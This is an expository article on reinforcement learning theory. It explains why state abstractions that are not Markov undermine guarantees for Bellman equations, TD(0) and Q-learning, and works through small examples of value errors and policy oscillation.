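# Why non-Markov state abstractions break reinforcement learning guarantees, and how the failure shows in practice

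## States, policies and the Markov property

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and a description of the new situation. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that each description contains everything about the past that affects the future. A description that meets this standard is called a Markov state.

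Agents rarely act on a full description of their environment. A camera image, for example, holds far more detail than a learner can use, so the designer, or a neural network that learns alongside the agent, compresses it. Researchers call this state abstraction. It makes learning feasible, but it can discard information that the agent needs to predict what comes next. The compressed state is then no longer Markov, and the standard guarantees do not apply as stated. Understanding what goes wrong requires knowing what those guarantees are and where their proofs use the Markov property.

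### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the interaction is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

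Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of a reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, the rule may depend on the entire history of states and actions, and it may be randomised. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every time step. If it is also deterministic, it always picks the same action in a given state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives practical reasons to prefer stationary deterministic policies. A history-dependent policy can require a record of everything that has happened, and a randomised one is hard to justify to practitioners,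 for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

Two functions measure how good a policy π is. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s and follows π from then on. V* and Q* denote the highest values that any policy can achieve.

A small MDP from Grand-Clément makes this concrete. It has three states, which we can name start, good and bad, and two actions, left and right. From start, left leads to good with probability 0.8 and to bad with probability 0.2, while right has the reverse odds. From good and from bad, either action leads back to start. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves good and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the values of the policy that always goes left satisfy

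V(start) = 0.9 × [0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(bad)]

V(good) = 1 + 0.9 V(start)

V(bad) = 0.9 V(start)

and the solution is V(start) ≈ 3.79, V(good) ≈ 4.41 and V(bad) ≈ 3.41. An agent that goes right once and left ever after can expect about 3.25 from start. One that always goes right can expect only about 0.95.

### The Markov property

Let zₜ be whatever the agent treats as its state at time t, and let hₜ stand for everything before it: all earlier states, actions and rewards. The representation z is Markov if it meets two conditions, for every action and every possible history. The next-state condition is

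Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ, hₜ) = Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

and the reward condition is

Pr(rₜ | zₜ₊₁, zₜ, aₜ, hₜ) = Pr(rₜ | zₜ₊₁, zₜ, aₜ).

In words, once the agent knows its current state and action, the rest of its history does not improve its predictions of the next state or reward. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) divides the property in the same way but requires only that history leave the expected reward unchanged. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses a single condition on the next state and reward jointly, which is equivalent to the pair of conditions above by the chain rule of probability.

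*Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) calls an observation a Markov state only if it keeps the Markov property however the agent chooses its actions, so long as the choice depends only on past information. Suppose the agent in the three-state example could not tell good from bad and always went left. Its reward on leaving would be 1 with probability 0.8 whatever had happened before, so its data would look Markov. Once it began to vary its actions, the last action would help to predict the reward, and the property would fail. The property is easy to refute in principle, because Szepesvári proves that it is enough to find two histories that end in the same state and action but give different probabilities to some next state and reward.

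Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state and not on the decision process. This view is more useful because the same environment can have Markov and non-Markov descriptions, and a poor description may become Markov once the designer adds some memory to it. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the state for a conversational agent can be the transcript of the whole conversation so far. Szepesvári considers it bad practice to call an observation a "state" if it lacks the property, but researchers on abstraction usually say "abstract state" whether or not it is Markov.

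### Why the best policy needs no memory

If the state is Markov, then among all policies, including those that use the full history, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state simultaneously. This holds even though there are infinitely many history-dependent policies and, in the three-state example, only eight stationary deterministic ones.

The proof first considers the rewards still available after the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and landed in s′. Agarwal and colleagues take an arbitrary policy π, which may use the whole history, and construct an "offset" policy that behaves from s′ exactly as π would after (s, a, r). By the Markov property, the rewards that π collects from s′ onwards have the same distribution as those the offset policy collects in a fresh run starting in s′. Every policy is also the offset of some other policy,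 so the best achievable continuation is worth γV*(s′), whatever s, a and r were. This step fails without the Markov property, because s, a and r could then help predict what happens after s′.

It follows that the value of an action breaks into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the best continuation. This is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

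The equation has exactly one solution, even though Q* appears on both sides. Its right-hand side defines an operator T that turns any table of guesses Q into a new table TQ. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, their maxima over actions differ by at most d in any state. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. An operator that always shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, which for T is Q*.

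Because T is a contraction, we can also compute the values by value iteration, which starts from any table and applies T repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, the maximum possible error falls by a factor of ten about every 22 rounds. In the three-state example, starting from a table of zeros, the successive estimates of V(start) are 0, 0.72, 0.72, 1.30 and so on, approaching 3.79.

What remains is to show that acting greedily on Q*, which means taking the action with the highest value in each state, cannot lose to a cleverer policy with a memory. Grand-Clément lets an arbitrary history-dependent policy π′ play for one step from state sₜ, after which the game stops and pays out γV*(sₜ₊₁). The policy's expected payoff is

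Σₐ π′(a | history) × [r(sₜ, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | sₜ, a) V*(s′)].

This is a weighted average of the quantities in the square brackets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is V*(sₜ) by the Bellman equation. Repeating the argument over many steps shows that the rewards of π′, plus a discounted final value, total at most V* of the starting state. The discounted final value shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, so the value of π′ is at most V*. The value of the greedy policy is exactly V*, because V* also satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy's values, which has only one solution.

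In the displayed sum, the history appears only in the weights π′(a | history). The term in square brackets depends only on sₜ and a, so the best action is the same for every history that ends in sₜ. Memory therefore can't improve the policy. Randomisation can't either, because it only mixes the best action with others that are no better. If the transition probabilities or rewards also depended on the history, the best action could differ between histories that end in sₜ, and no single action would be guaranteed to be best for all of them.

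Learned values are never exact, but the loss from acting on them is bounded. Agarwal and colleagues show that if every entry of a table Q is within ε of Q*, the greedy policy for Q loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. At γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to twenty times the error.

### Learning values from experience

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards, and a learning agent has neither. It has only a stream of experience, from which it adjusts its estimates a little at a time. Monte Carlo evaluation is the most direct way to do so. The agent follows a policy, waits until it knows the return that actually followed a visit to sₜ, and moves its estimate towards it:

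V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. The drawback is the wait. The method needs a complete episode, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), whereas the temporal-difference method TD(0) has its target ready after a single step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

TD(0) replaces the unknown remainder of the return with the current estimate for the next state. In the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto use the term *bootstrapping* for updating one estimate from another. With these updates, the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the table one state at a time. In the three-state example, with all estimates at zero and α = 0.5, a first trip from start to good and back raises V(good) to 0.5. The next move from start to good gives no reward, but it raises V(start) to 0.225 because the update uses V(good).

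TD(0) relies on the Markov assumption when it uses the term γV(sₜ₊₁). The estimate V(good) pools the agent's experience after all its visits to good, regardless of how it got there. This pooled estimate is valid for a particular visit only if the route to good does not affect what follows. A Markov state meets this condition, and the policy's true value function is then the unique fixed point of the repeated one-step updates.

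Q-learning applies the same idea to the optimal action values:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The ideal target would contain the true optimal value of the next state. The agent does not know this value, so the algorithm substitutes its current best estimate, as *Structure learning with Temporal Gaussian Mixture for model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explicitly sets out. The update is a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation, and it allows the agent to learn about the best policy while a different one, the behaviour policy, generates the data. It relies on the Markov assumption in two ways. As in TD(0), the estimate for sₜ₊₁ has to account for all later rewards, and the maximum over a assumes that the best next action depends only on sₜ₊₁.

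Monte Carlo evaluation needs neither assumption, because its target is the return the agent actually received. Averaged over enough visits to a state, these returns approach the expected return after seeing that state under the policy in use, even if the "state" is a summary that leaves out something important. Allen and colleagues draw the same contrast and place the two methods at the ends of a family called TD(λ), where λ = 0 gives TD(0), λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo evaluation, and values in between blend the two kinds of target.

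### Abstractions, hidden states and beliefs

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each ground state s to an abstract state z = φ(s). The ground state is a full description of the environment and is assumed to be Markov. Usually φ maps many ground states to the same z, so the agent has fewer states to learn about. An agent that chooses its action from the current z alone follows a memoryless policy, and it must behave identically in all the ground states that share that z. The 2021 paper by Allen and colleagues defines the available policies by this constraint.

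An older way to describe the same situation is as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see, with a set of observations and a function Φ(o | s) that gives the probability of observation o in hidden state s. Observations in a POMDP can be noisy, and an abstraction is the special case in which each ground state always produces the same observation.

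An agent in a POMDP can always recover a Markov state by brute force, since its complete history is one. But the history grows with every step. The belief state is a more compact alternative: a probability distribution over the ground states given the whole history, b(s) = Pr(s | history). The agent does not need to keep the history in order to maintain it, because, as *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) explains, Bayes' rule yields each belief from the one before. In the form given in *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), adapted to the notation here, the new belief after action a and observation o is

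b′(s′) ∝ Φ(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum is the predicted probability of reaching s′ after the action, the factor Φ(o | s′) corrects that prediction using the observation, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that in the three-state example the agent recognises start but has only a noisy light to tell good from bad. The light comes on with probability 0.9 in good and 0.3 in bad. If the agent goes left and sees the light, its belief that it is in good is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92. If it goes right and sees the light, that belief is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. The observation is the same in both cases, but the belief state is different, and the expected reward for leaving differs by a factor of more than two.

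The belief state is Markov because it contains everything the history reveals about the current ground state. The ground state is itself Markov, so the probabilities of the next observation and the reward depend only on the current ground state and the action. The next belief is then a fixed function of the current belief, the action and the new observation, which includes the reward if the agent sees it. Both conditions hold, so the whole theory of optimal stationary policies applies, with beliefs in place of states. However, even three ground states give rise to a continuum of possible beliefs.

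An agent that learns from experience faces a more serious obstacle, because it usually has no model of the environment. Every number in the example came from such a model, with 0.8 and 0.2 taken from the transition probabilities and 0.9 and 0.3 from the observation function. In the setting that Allen and colleagues study, the agent does not even know which hidden states exist. Most agents therefore use an agent state that is easier to compute, a summary they update from their history step by step, such as the last few video frames or the memory of a recurrent neural network. An agent state may be Markov, but unlike a belief state, it is not guaranteed to be.

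## How an abstraction makes the future depend on the past

The ground state is Markov by assumption, so any dependence on history must come from the abstraction. It arises when the abstraction merges ground states that have different futures and the agent's past also contains evidence about which of them it is in. A record of earlier steps can then distinguish between the merged states, which improves the agent's predictions.

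### Four ground states and three abstract states

The 2021 paper by Allen and colleagues demonstrates the effect on an MDP with four ground states, which we can call s₀ to s₃, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The abstraction merges s₁ and s₂ into one abstract state, B, and keeps s₀ and s₃ apart as A and C. The agent can enter B only by taking a₁ and can leave it only by taking a₀. The following deterministic transitions fit this description:

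| Ground state | Abstract state | Next state after a₀ | Next state after a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | A | s₀ | s₁ |
| s₁ | B | s₀ | s₂ |
| s₂ | B | s₃ | s₁ |
| s₃ | C | s₃ | s₂ |

Suppose that the agent is in B and takes a₀. It lands in A if the ground state was s₁ and in C if it was s₂. With equal weight on the two, the probability of reaching A is

Pr(A | B, a₀) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now suppose that the agent also remembers the step before, when it was in A and took a₁. The only way from A into B ends in s₁, so all the weight moves there:

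Pr(A | B, a₀, after A and a₁) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If the agent had come from C instead, the probability would be 0, so the next-state condition fails. The environment is deterministic, so the apparent randomness in B comes entirely from the merge.

Replacing the arbitrary weight of 0.5 with a better number would not remove the problem. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Allen and colleagues use a different four-state MDP in which 0.5 is a true frequency. The agent starts in state 2 or state 4 with equal probability and goes left, which takes it to state 1 or state 3. The abstraction merges these two states. When the agent then goes right, it reaches state 2 in half of all episodes, but in every episode that began in state 2. History therefore improves the prediction even though the average is correct.

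An abstraction can make rewards depend on the past in the same way. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which the agent's first action, a or b, sends it to one of two ground states that the abstraction merges. When the agent then takes a, the result depends on its first action. If that was a, the agent always reaches state 3 and its expected reward is 0, but if it was b, the agent never reaches state 3 and its expected reward is 1. An agent that remembers its previous action can tell the two cases apart.

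### Why no fixed window is long enough

Remembering one action is not enough in the example with A, B and C, because the agent can stay in B. Each time it takes a₁ there, it moves from s₁ to s₂ or back. If it enters from A and then takes a₁ N times, it is in s₁ when N is even and in s₂ when N is odd. If it enters from C, the reverse holds. The N repetitions look the same in both cases, so to tell which state it is in, the agent has to remember the last N + 1 steps, back to the one on which it entered B. N has no upper limit, so any fixed window is too short for some stays in B.

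How often this happens depends on the behaviour policy. Suppose the agent takes a₁ with probability p on every step and remembers the last k steps. In the long run, it cannot tell s₁ from s₂ for a fraction pᵏ of its time in B, because the k steps it remembers contain only B and a₁. With k = 4, that is one step in sixteen at p = 0.5 but about two in three at p = 0.9. A designer who tested the window on random actions might think it nearly sufficient, then see it fail once learning made a₁ more common.

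One bit of memory is enough here if the agent sets it on entering B, according to where the agent came from, and flips it at every a₁. But this update rule requires knowledge of the hidden structure, which a learning agent does not start with.

A single step of history can expose the problem, although repairing it takes more. Allen and colleagues prove that if history of any length changes the probabilities of the ground states within an abstract state, then a single step of history also changes them in some situation.

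### The light switch

In a more intuitive example, a household robot's goal is to sleep in a dark bedroom, but the light switch is in the hallway. The robot can move between the two rooms, toggle the switch in the hallway, or sleep in the bedroom. Sleeping earns +1 if the light is off and −1 if it is on, and every other action earns 0. There are four ground states, one for each combination of room and light.

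From the lit bedroom, the robot should move to the hallway, toggle the switch, move back and sleep. If its camera can see the switch's position, the current image is a Markov state. If it can't, the hallway looks the same whether the bedroom light is on or off. The robot can then predict whether the bedroom will be dark only if it remembers whether the light was on when it left and how many times it has toggled the switch since.

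A robot without memory must choose by the same rule every time it is in the hallway. If it always toggles the light, it never leaves the hallway, and if it always moves, it returns to the bedroom with the light unchanged. So no deterministic memoryless policy earns the +1 when the robot starts in the lit bedroom. A memoryless robot that tosses a fair coin in the hallway eventually succeeds. If the episode ends when it sleeps and γ = 0.9, its expected return from the lit bedroom is about 0.46, compared with 0.73 for a robot that remembers.

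### Losses in the sensor and losses in the encoder

The two hallway states can become indistinguishable either in the camera image or in the encoder, the neural network that compresses the image. If the camera is too coarse to show the position of the switch, no processing of the current image will recover it, and the robot needs either memory or a better camera. If the image shows the position but the encoder discards those few pixels, a better encoder would restore the Markov property without any memory.

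Allen and colleagues study the encoder's part of the problem. They assume that the raw observation is itself Markov, so their "ground state" can be a camera image even though the environment may run on a much more compact hidden state. This assumption limits how far their results extend, because an encoder that receives only the current image cannot recover information the camera misses. An agent with access only to the abstract state cannot tell whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault, because the two together act as a single map from the environment to z.

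An encoder can also lose information when its input is the full history. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) defines an abstraction as a map from histories to a finite set of states. In one of its examples, a helper robot has been going through the kitchen cabinets since morning and reduces that history to a shopping list. If the list leaves out which cabinets the robot has already checked, the list's next change may depend on history that the state no longer contains. Compression is still hard to avoid. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length, and an agent typically sees each one too few times to gather accurate statistics.

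### How much each hidden state counts

The figure of 0.5 in the four-state example depended on equal weights for s₁ and s₂. In general, a designer can build a model of the abstract states by giving each ground state s a weight w(s), with the weights in each abstract state adding up to 1, and then averaging:

P_w(z′ | z, a) = Σ_{s in z} w(s) Σ_{s′ in z′} P(s′ | s, a)

r_w(z, a) = Σ_{s in z} w(s) r(s, a)

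Vereecken and colleagues stress that this recipe does not specify the weights, so one abstraction can produce many different abstract MDPs. For the model to match what the agent experiences, w(s) must be the probability that the agent is in s when it sees z. Allen and colleagues calculate that probability from the starting distribution and the behaviour policy by following the distribution over ground states forward one step at a time and rescaling it within each abstract state.

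The result can change over time even if the policy does not. Suppose that the agent in the four-state example starts in s₀ and takes a₁ with probability p on every step. If it is in B after one step, it must be in s₁, which therefore has weight 1. After two steps, it is in s₁ if it took a₀ and then a₁, which has probability (1 − p)p, and in s₂ if it took a₁ twice, which has probability p². The weight of s₁ is then

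(1 − p)p / [(1 − p)p + p²] = 1 − p.

So at the second step, the probability that a₀ leads from B to A is 0.9 for an agent that rarely takes a₁ (p = 0.1) and 0.1 for one that usually takes it (p = 0.9). At p = 0.5, the weight of s₁ over the first five steps is 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.625, and it gradually settles at 0.5.

In this example, the long-run weights are equal for every p strictly between 0 and 1, but the policy can also have a lasting effect. Recall the three-state MDP in which left usually leads from start to good and right usually leads to bad. If the abstraction merges good and bad, then good has a weight of 0.8 under a policy that always goes left and 0.2 under one that always goes right. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) gives the general formula,

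w_π(s) = d_π(s) / Σ_{s′ in z} d_π(s′),

where d_π(s) measures how often policy π visits s, and z is the abstract state that contains s. The Markov model with these weights is the effective MDP of the behaviour policy.

The behaviour policy can also skew the recorded transitions if it uses information that the abstract state lacks. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are equally common, and that a supervisor who can see the ground state controls the agent. The supervisor takes a₀ nine times out of ten in s₁ but only once in ten in s₂. In the recorded data, a₀ then leads from B to A with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, because the supervisor's choice is evidence about the ground state. If the agent chose its actions by coin toss instead, a₀ would lead to A only half the time. The general formula in Allen and colleagues corrects for this with a factor π(a | s), which cancels for memoryless policies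 because they treat s₁ and s₂ alike.

### A model that is Markov by construction

If the designer fixes the weights, the averaged probabilities depend only on z and a, so the resulting model is Markov whatever the real environment is like. Allen and colleagues call such a model "Markov by construction". *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* uses the term "surrogate MDP" for a model built as if the abstraction were Markov.

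Such a model describes an imaginary environment that redraws the hidden ground state at every step with the same probabilities. In the four-state example with equal weights, an agent that had just moved from A to B would return to A after a₀ only half the time in this imaginary environment, but always in the real one.

The error can be large enough to hide which action is best. Take the three-state MDP again, merge good and bad, and use the weights of the policy that always goes left. In the effective MDP, both actions lead from start to the merged state for certain, and leaving that state earns 0.8 on average. The value of start therefore satisfies

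V(start) = 0.9 × [0.8 + 0.9 V(start)],

which gives 3.79. This is exactly right for always going left. But left and right are identical in the model, so it also predicts 3.79 for always going right, which is really worth 0.95. Weights from the other policy would give 0.95 for both. Neither model gives a planner any reason to prefer left, even though always going left is the optimal policy and needs no memory. The abstract state is good enough to carry out the best policy here, but the averaged model is not good enough to find it.

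*Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions* (Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bellman equation to argue that an abstract state should represent a distribution over ground states, which makes the weights part of the abstract state's meaning. It also characterises when the resulting process is Markov.

The choice of weights makes no difference if, for every action, all the ground states in z have the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each abstract state, because every weighted average is then the same. Abstractions with this property are called model-irrelevance abstractions. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) extends the definition to histories and requires only that expected rewards match, because this is enough to preserve the optimal values.

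An abstraction can also remain Markov when the merged states have different futures, as long as the history gives no evidence about which one the agent is in. Suppose a fair coin toss chose between s₁ and s₂ each time the agent entered B or took a₁ inside it. The probability of reaching A after a₀ would then be 0.5 whatever the history, so memory would not improve the prediction.

### The constant abstraction

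The most extreme abstraction maps every ground state to the same abstract state, z₀. It trivially meets the next-state condition, because the next abstract state is always z₀ and history can't improve that prediction. Meeting the condition means little here, because the abstraction discards all the information that distinguishes ground states, including both what there was to predict and the evidence for predicting it.

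The reward condition is harder to meet. Suppose that an agent in the three-state MDP chooses left or right by a coin toss and that the abstraction merges all three states into z₀. In the long run, the agent spends half its time in start and a quarter each in good and bad, so its expected reward on any step is 0.25. Given that its last action was left, the expected reward is 0.4, and given that it was right, 0.1. If the agent has just received a reward of 1, it must be back in start, and its next reward will be 0. History therefore helps predict the reward, so z₀ is not a Markov state here. It would be one if the expected reward depended only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines whose odds never change.

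Allen and colleagues use the constant abstraction to distinguish two definitions. A *Markov state representation* is a Markov state in the usual sense. An abstraction is a *Markov state abstraction* if, for any policy in a given class, extra history does not change the probabilities of the ground states within the current abstract state. They say that the constant abstraction always produces a Markov state representation but is not necessarily a Markov state abstraction. The first claim holds when there are no rewards to predict, but not always, because their definition of a Markov state representation also covers rewards, and the coin-tossing agent violates that part of it.

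The second definition can reject the constant abstraction even then. Suppose the four-state example has no rewards and the abstraction merges all four states into z₀. Taking a₀ always puts the agent in s₀ or s₃, so an agent that remembers taking a₀ can rule out s₁ and s₂. It could not rule them out from z₀ alone, even though everything it observes is perfectly predictable.

The second definition can also exclude harmless abstractions. Suppose the robot's hallway has another switch, wired to nothing, and the abstraction drops only that switch's position. A robot that knows how the switch started and remembers flipping it can work out its position, so history changes the probabilities of the merged ground states. But history does not improve any prediction of the next abstract state or reward, so the abstraction meets the first definition but not the second. It would also meet the workshop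 version's definition, which covers only transitions and rewards. In that version, Allen and colleagues also prove that if history leaves the ground-state probabilities unchanged, the abstract transitions and rewards are Markov. The stricter condition is therefore sufficient for Markov predictions but not necessary.

Another way to rule out the trivial case is to predict raw observations rather than compressed ones. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* allows two histories to share a state only if, for every action, they give the same probabilities to the next raw observation and reward. The constant abstraction passes this test only if the past doesn't help predict either one. The drawback is that the state must keep details irrelevant to reward, including the position of the dead switch if it is in the camera's view.

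## Which guarantees fail, and what the algorithms learn instead

TD(0) and Q-learning can run on non-Markov abstract states, and they often settle on stable values. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows what a memoryless agent can achieve in this situation and which values it learns. Its counterexamples are POMDPs whose observations come from a state abstraction.

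### Two hidden states and one observation

Their main example has two ground states, a and b, and two actions, A and B. Action A always leads to a and action B to b, so the ground state records the last action. Repeating the last action gives a reward of −R, and switching gives R. The abstraction merges a and b, so the agent sees the same thing at every step.

An agent that could see the ground state would switch every time. The table compares that policy with three others that don't depend on the ground state.

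| Policy | Return | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch, using the ground state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Always take the same action | at most R − γR/(1 − γ) | at most −8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Take A and B in turn, using the time step | at least −R + γR/(1 − γ) | at least 8 |

A constant action can earn R only on the first step and earns −R on every later step. The alternating policy earns R on every step except possibly the first, where it loses R if its action repeats the previous one.

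With a Markov state, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies. Here a coin toss does better than both deterministic memoryless policies, and a rule that changes with the time step does better still, so the best policy need not be stationary. Singh and colleagues do not pursue such rules, because knowing the time requires a kind of memory, but later researchers have studied periodic policies of this kind.

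Merging the two states lowers the return of the best deterministic policy by at least 2γR/(1 − γ), which is 18 in the example. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R can make this loss arbitrarily large, and they conclude that performance need not decline gracefully as a problem becomes less Markov. But the size of R is partly a matter of units, so it matters more that the best deterministic memoryless policy earns the lowest possible reward on every step after the first.

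### No policy is best everywhere

In an MDP, one policy achieves the highest value in every state. Singh and colleagues show that a memoryless agent may have no such policy, whether we compare values at the ground states or at the observations.

The two-state problem shows this for ground states. Suppose the agent takes A with probability p at every step. If it starts in a, its expected return with R = 1 and γ = 0.9 is (1 − 2p) − 9(1 − 2p)², which is highest at p ≈ 0.47. If it starts in b, the best choice is p ≈ 0.53. The agent can't tell the two starts apart, so it must use the same p for both. If they are equally likely, p = 0.5 is best.

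Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the ground states that produce it, weighted by how often each one occurs under the policy. A change of policy can therefore alter an observation's value by changing the values of those ground states, how often each one occurs, or both.

Suppose an agent at a junction can take action A, which gives a reward of 100 and leads to a ground state where the next reward is −100. Action B gives −100 and leads to a different ground state where the next reward is 100. The episode then ends. The abstraction merges these two later states into one observation. With γ = 0.9, always taking A has a value of 10 at the junction and always taking B has a value of −10, so A is better there. But at the merged observation, the average value is −100 under A and 100 under B, because the two policies reach different ground states, though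 each of those states has the same value under both policies.

We therefore need a single score to rank policies. Singh and colleagues favour average reward per step. They prove that if we weight each observation's discounted value by how often the observation occurs under the policy, the total equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so both scores rank policies the same way. In the two-state problem, the average reward is −(1 − 2p)²R, which is highest at p = 0.5.

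### The equations that the algorithms solve

Singh and colleagues also prove what TD(0) and Q-learning converge to. Their theorems require that, under any stationary policy, the agent keeps visiting every ground state in stable long-run proportions. The agent must also shrink its step sizes in the usual way and never increase them.

If the agent follows a fixed memoryless policy π, TD(0) converges with probability 1 to the solution of

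V(z) = Σ_{s in z} w_π(s) [r_π(s) + γ Σ_{z′} P_π(z′ | s) V(z′)].

Here w_π(s) is the long-run probability that the ground state is s when the agent sees z, and r_π and P_π average the rewards and transitions over the actions that π takes. For Q-learning, the behaviour policy μ must also be fixed and must give every action a positive probability everywhere. The limit then solves

Q(z, a) = Σ_{s in z} w_μ(s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{z′} P(z′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)].

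These are the Bellman equations of the effective MDP, the averaged model from the previous section. The agent's data come from the real environment, but its value estimates converge to the values of this model.

With a Markov state, the behaviour policy affects how fast Q-learning converges but not what it converges to, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is a large part of the algorithm's appeal, because any exploration policy that meets this condition will work. Without a Markov state, the behaviour policy μ determines the weights w_μ, which determine the values Q-learning converges to. Singh and colleagues conclude that no algorithm for partially observable problems can be independent of the behaviour policy in this way.

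### Why a greedy learner keeps switching

The two-state problem shows how much the behaviour policy matters. Singh and colleagues do not calculate the learned values for it, but they follow from the theorem in a few lines. Suppose that the behaviour policy takes A with probability p. The ground state records the last action, so in the long run it is a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The average reward for each action is therefore

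r(A) = p(−R) + (1 − p)R = (1 − 2p)R

r(B) = pR + (1 − p)(−R) = (2p − 1)R.

Both actions lead back to the single observation, so they have the same continuation value. It cancels when we subtract one learned value from the other:

Q(A) − Q(B) = 2(1 − 2p)R.

The agent therefore learns to favour whichever action it takes less often. The rarer action usually follows the more common one, so it usually counts as a switch and earns R. But it would lose that advantage if the agent always took it.

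With p = 0.9, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the learned values are Q(A) = 6.4 and Q(B) = 8, so the greedy policy always takes B. An agent that followed this policy would earn an average of 0.8 on its first step and −1 on every later step. Its expected discounted return would be −8.2, which is 16.2 below the learned value of B.

On the same data, TD(0) gives the correct value of the behaviour policy, −6.4, because it evaluates the same policy that produced the weights. Q-learning uses those weights to evaluate a different policy, which would change them.

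Suppose the agent repeatedly learns these limiting values and then takes the greedy action with probability 0.9. It moves from p = 0.9 to p = 0.1, finds that A looks better there, and moves back. This cycle continues indefinitely, and the agent earns −0.64 per step in every phase, whereas choosing actions by coin toss would earn 0.

No such cycle can occur in an MDP if the agent evaluates its policy exactly before each greedy change, because, as *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* explains, each change to a suboptimal policy then improves it. The cycle is consistent with the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which requires a fixed behaviour policy. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, note that Q-learning can fail to converge on very simple non-Markov problems. In such problems, they see an advantage in algorithms whose values depend on the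 policy they are running, because the agent can evaluate a policy only while following it.

### Oscillation when a good policy exists

The two-state problem has no good deterministic memoryless policy, so one might blame the oscillation on that. But Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example in which the optimal policy is both memoryless and deterministic. The agent makes one choice, left or right, at a starting state that it recognises. It then passes through two more states and the episode ends. The value table has only two entries, x and y, for the four later states:

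| Path | True value of first state | True value of second state |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 (entry x) | 1 (entry y) |
| Right | 2 (entry y) | 3 (entry x) |

Rewards are undiscounted and the first move gives no reward, so going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The agent knows where each move leads and picks the one with the higher entry in its table.

An agent that always goes left learns x = 0 and y = 1, the correct values for the states it visits. Going right leads to a state that uses entry y, so right looks better, by 1 to 0. Once the agent always goes right, it learns x = 3 and y = 2, again correct for the states it visits. Left now looks better, by 3 to 2, so the policy alternates forever. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the entries are x = 3ρ and y = 1 + ρ. Left looks better whenever ρ exceeds one half, so the estimates favour the rarer action, as in the two-state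 problem.

The outcome gets worse if the second state on the left is worth −1 instead of 1. Then x = 3ρ and y = 3ρ − 1, so left looks better at every ρ, and the agent settles permanently on the worst available policy. A learner that has stopped changing its policy may therefore do no better than one that oscillates.

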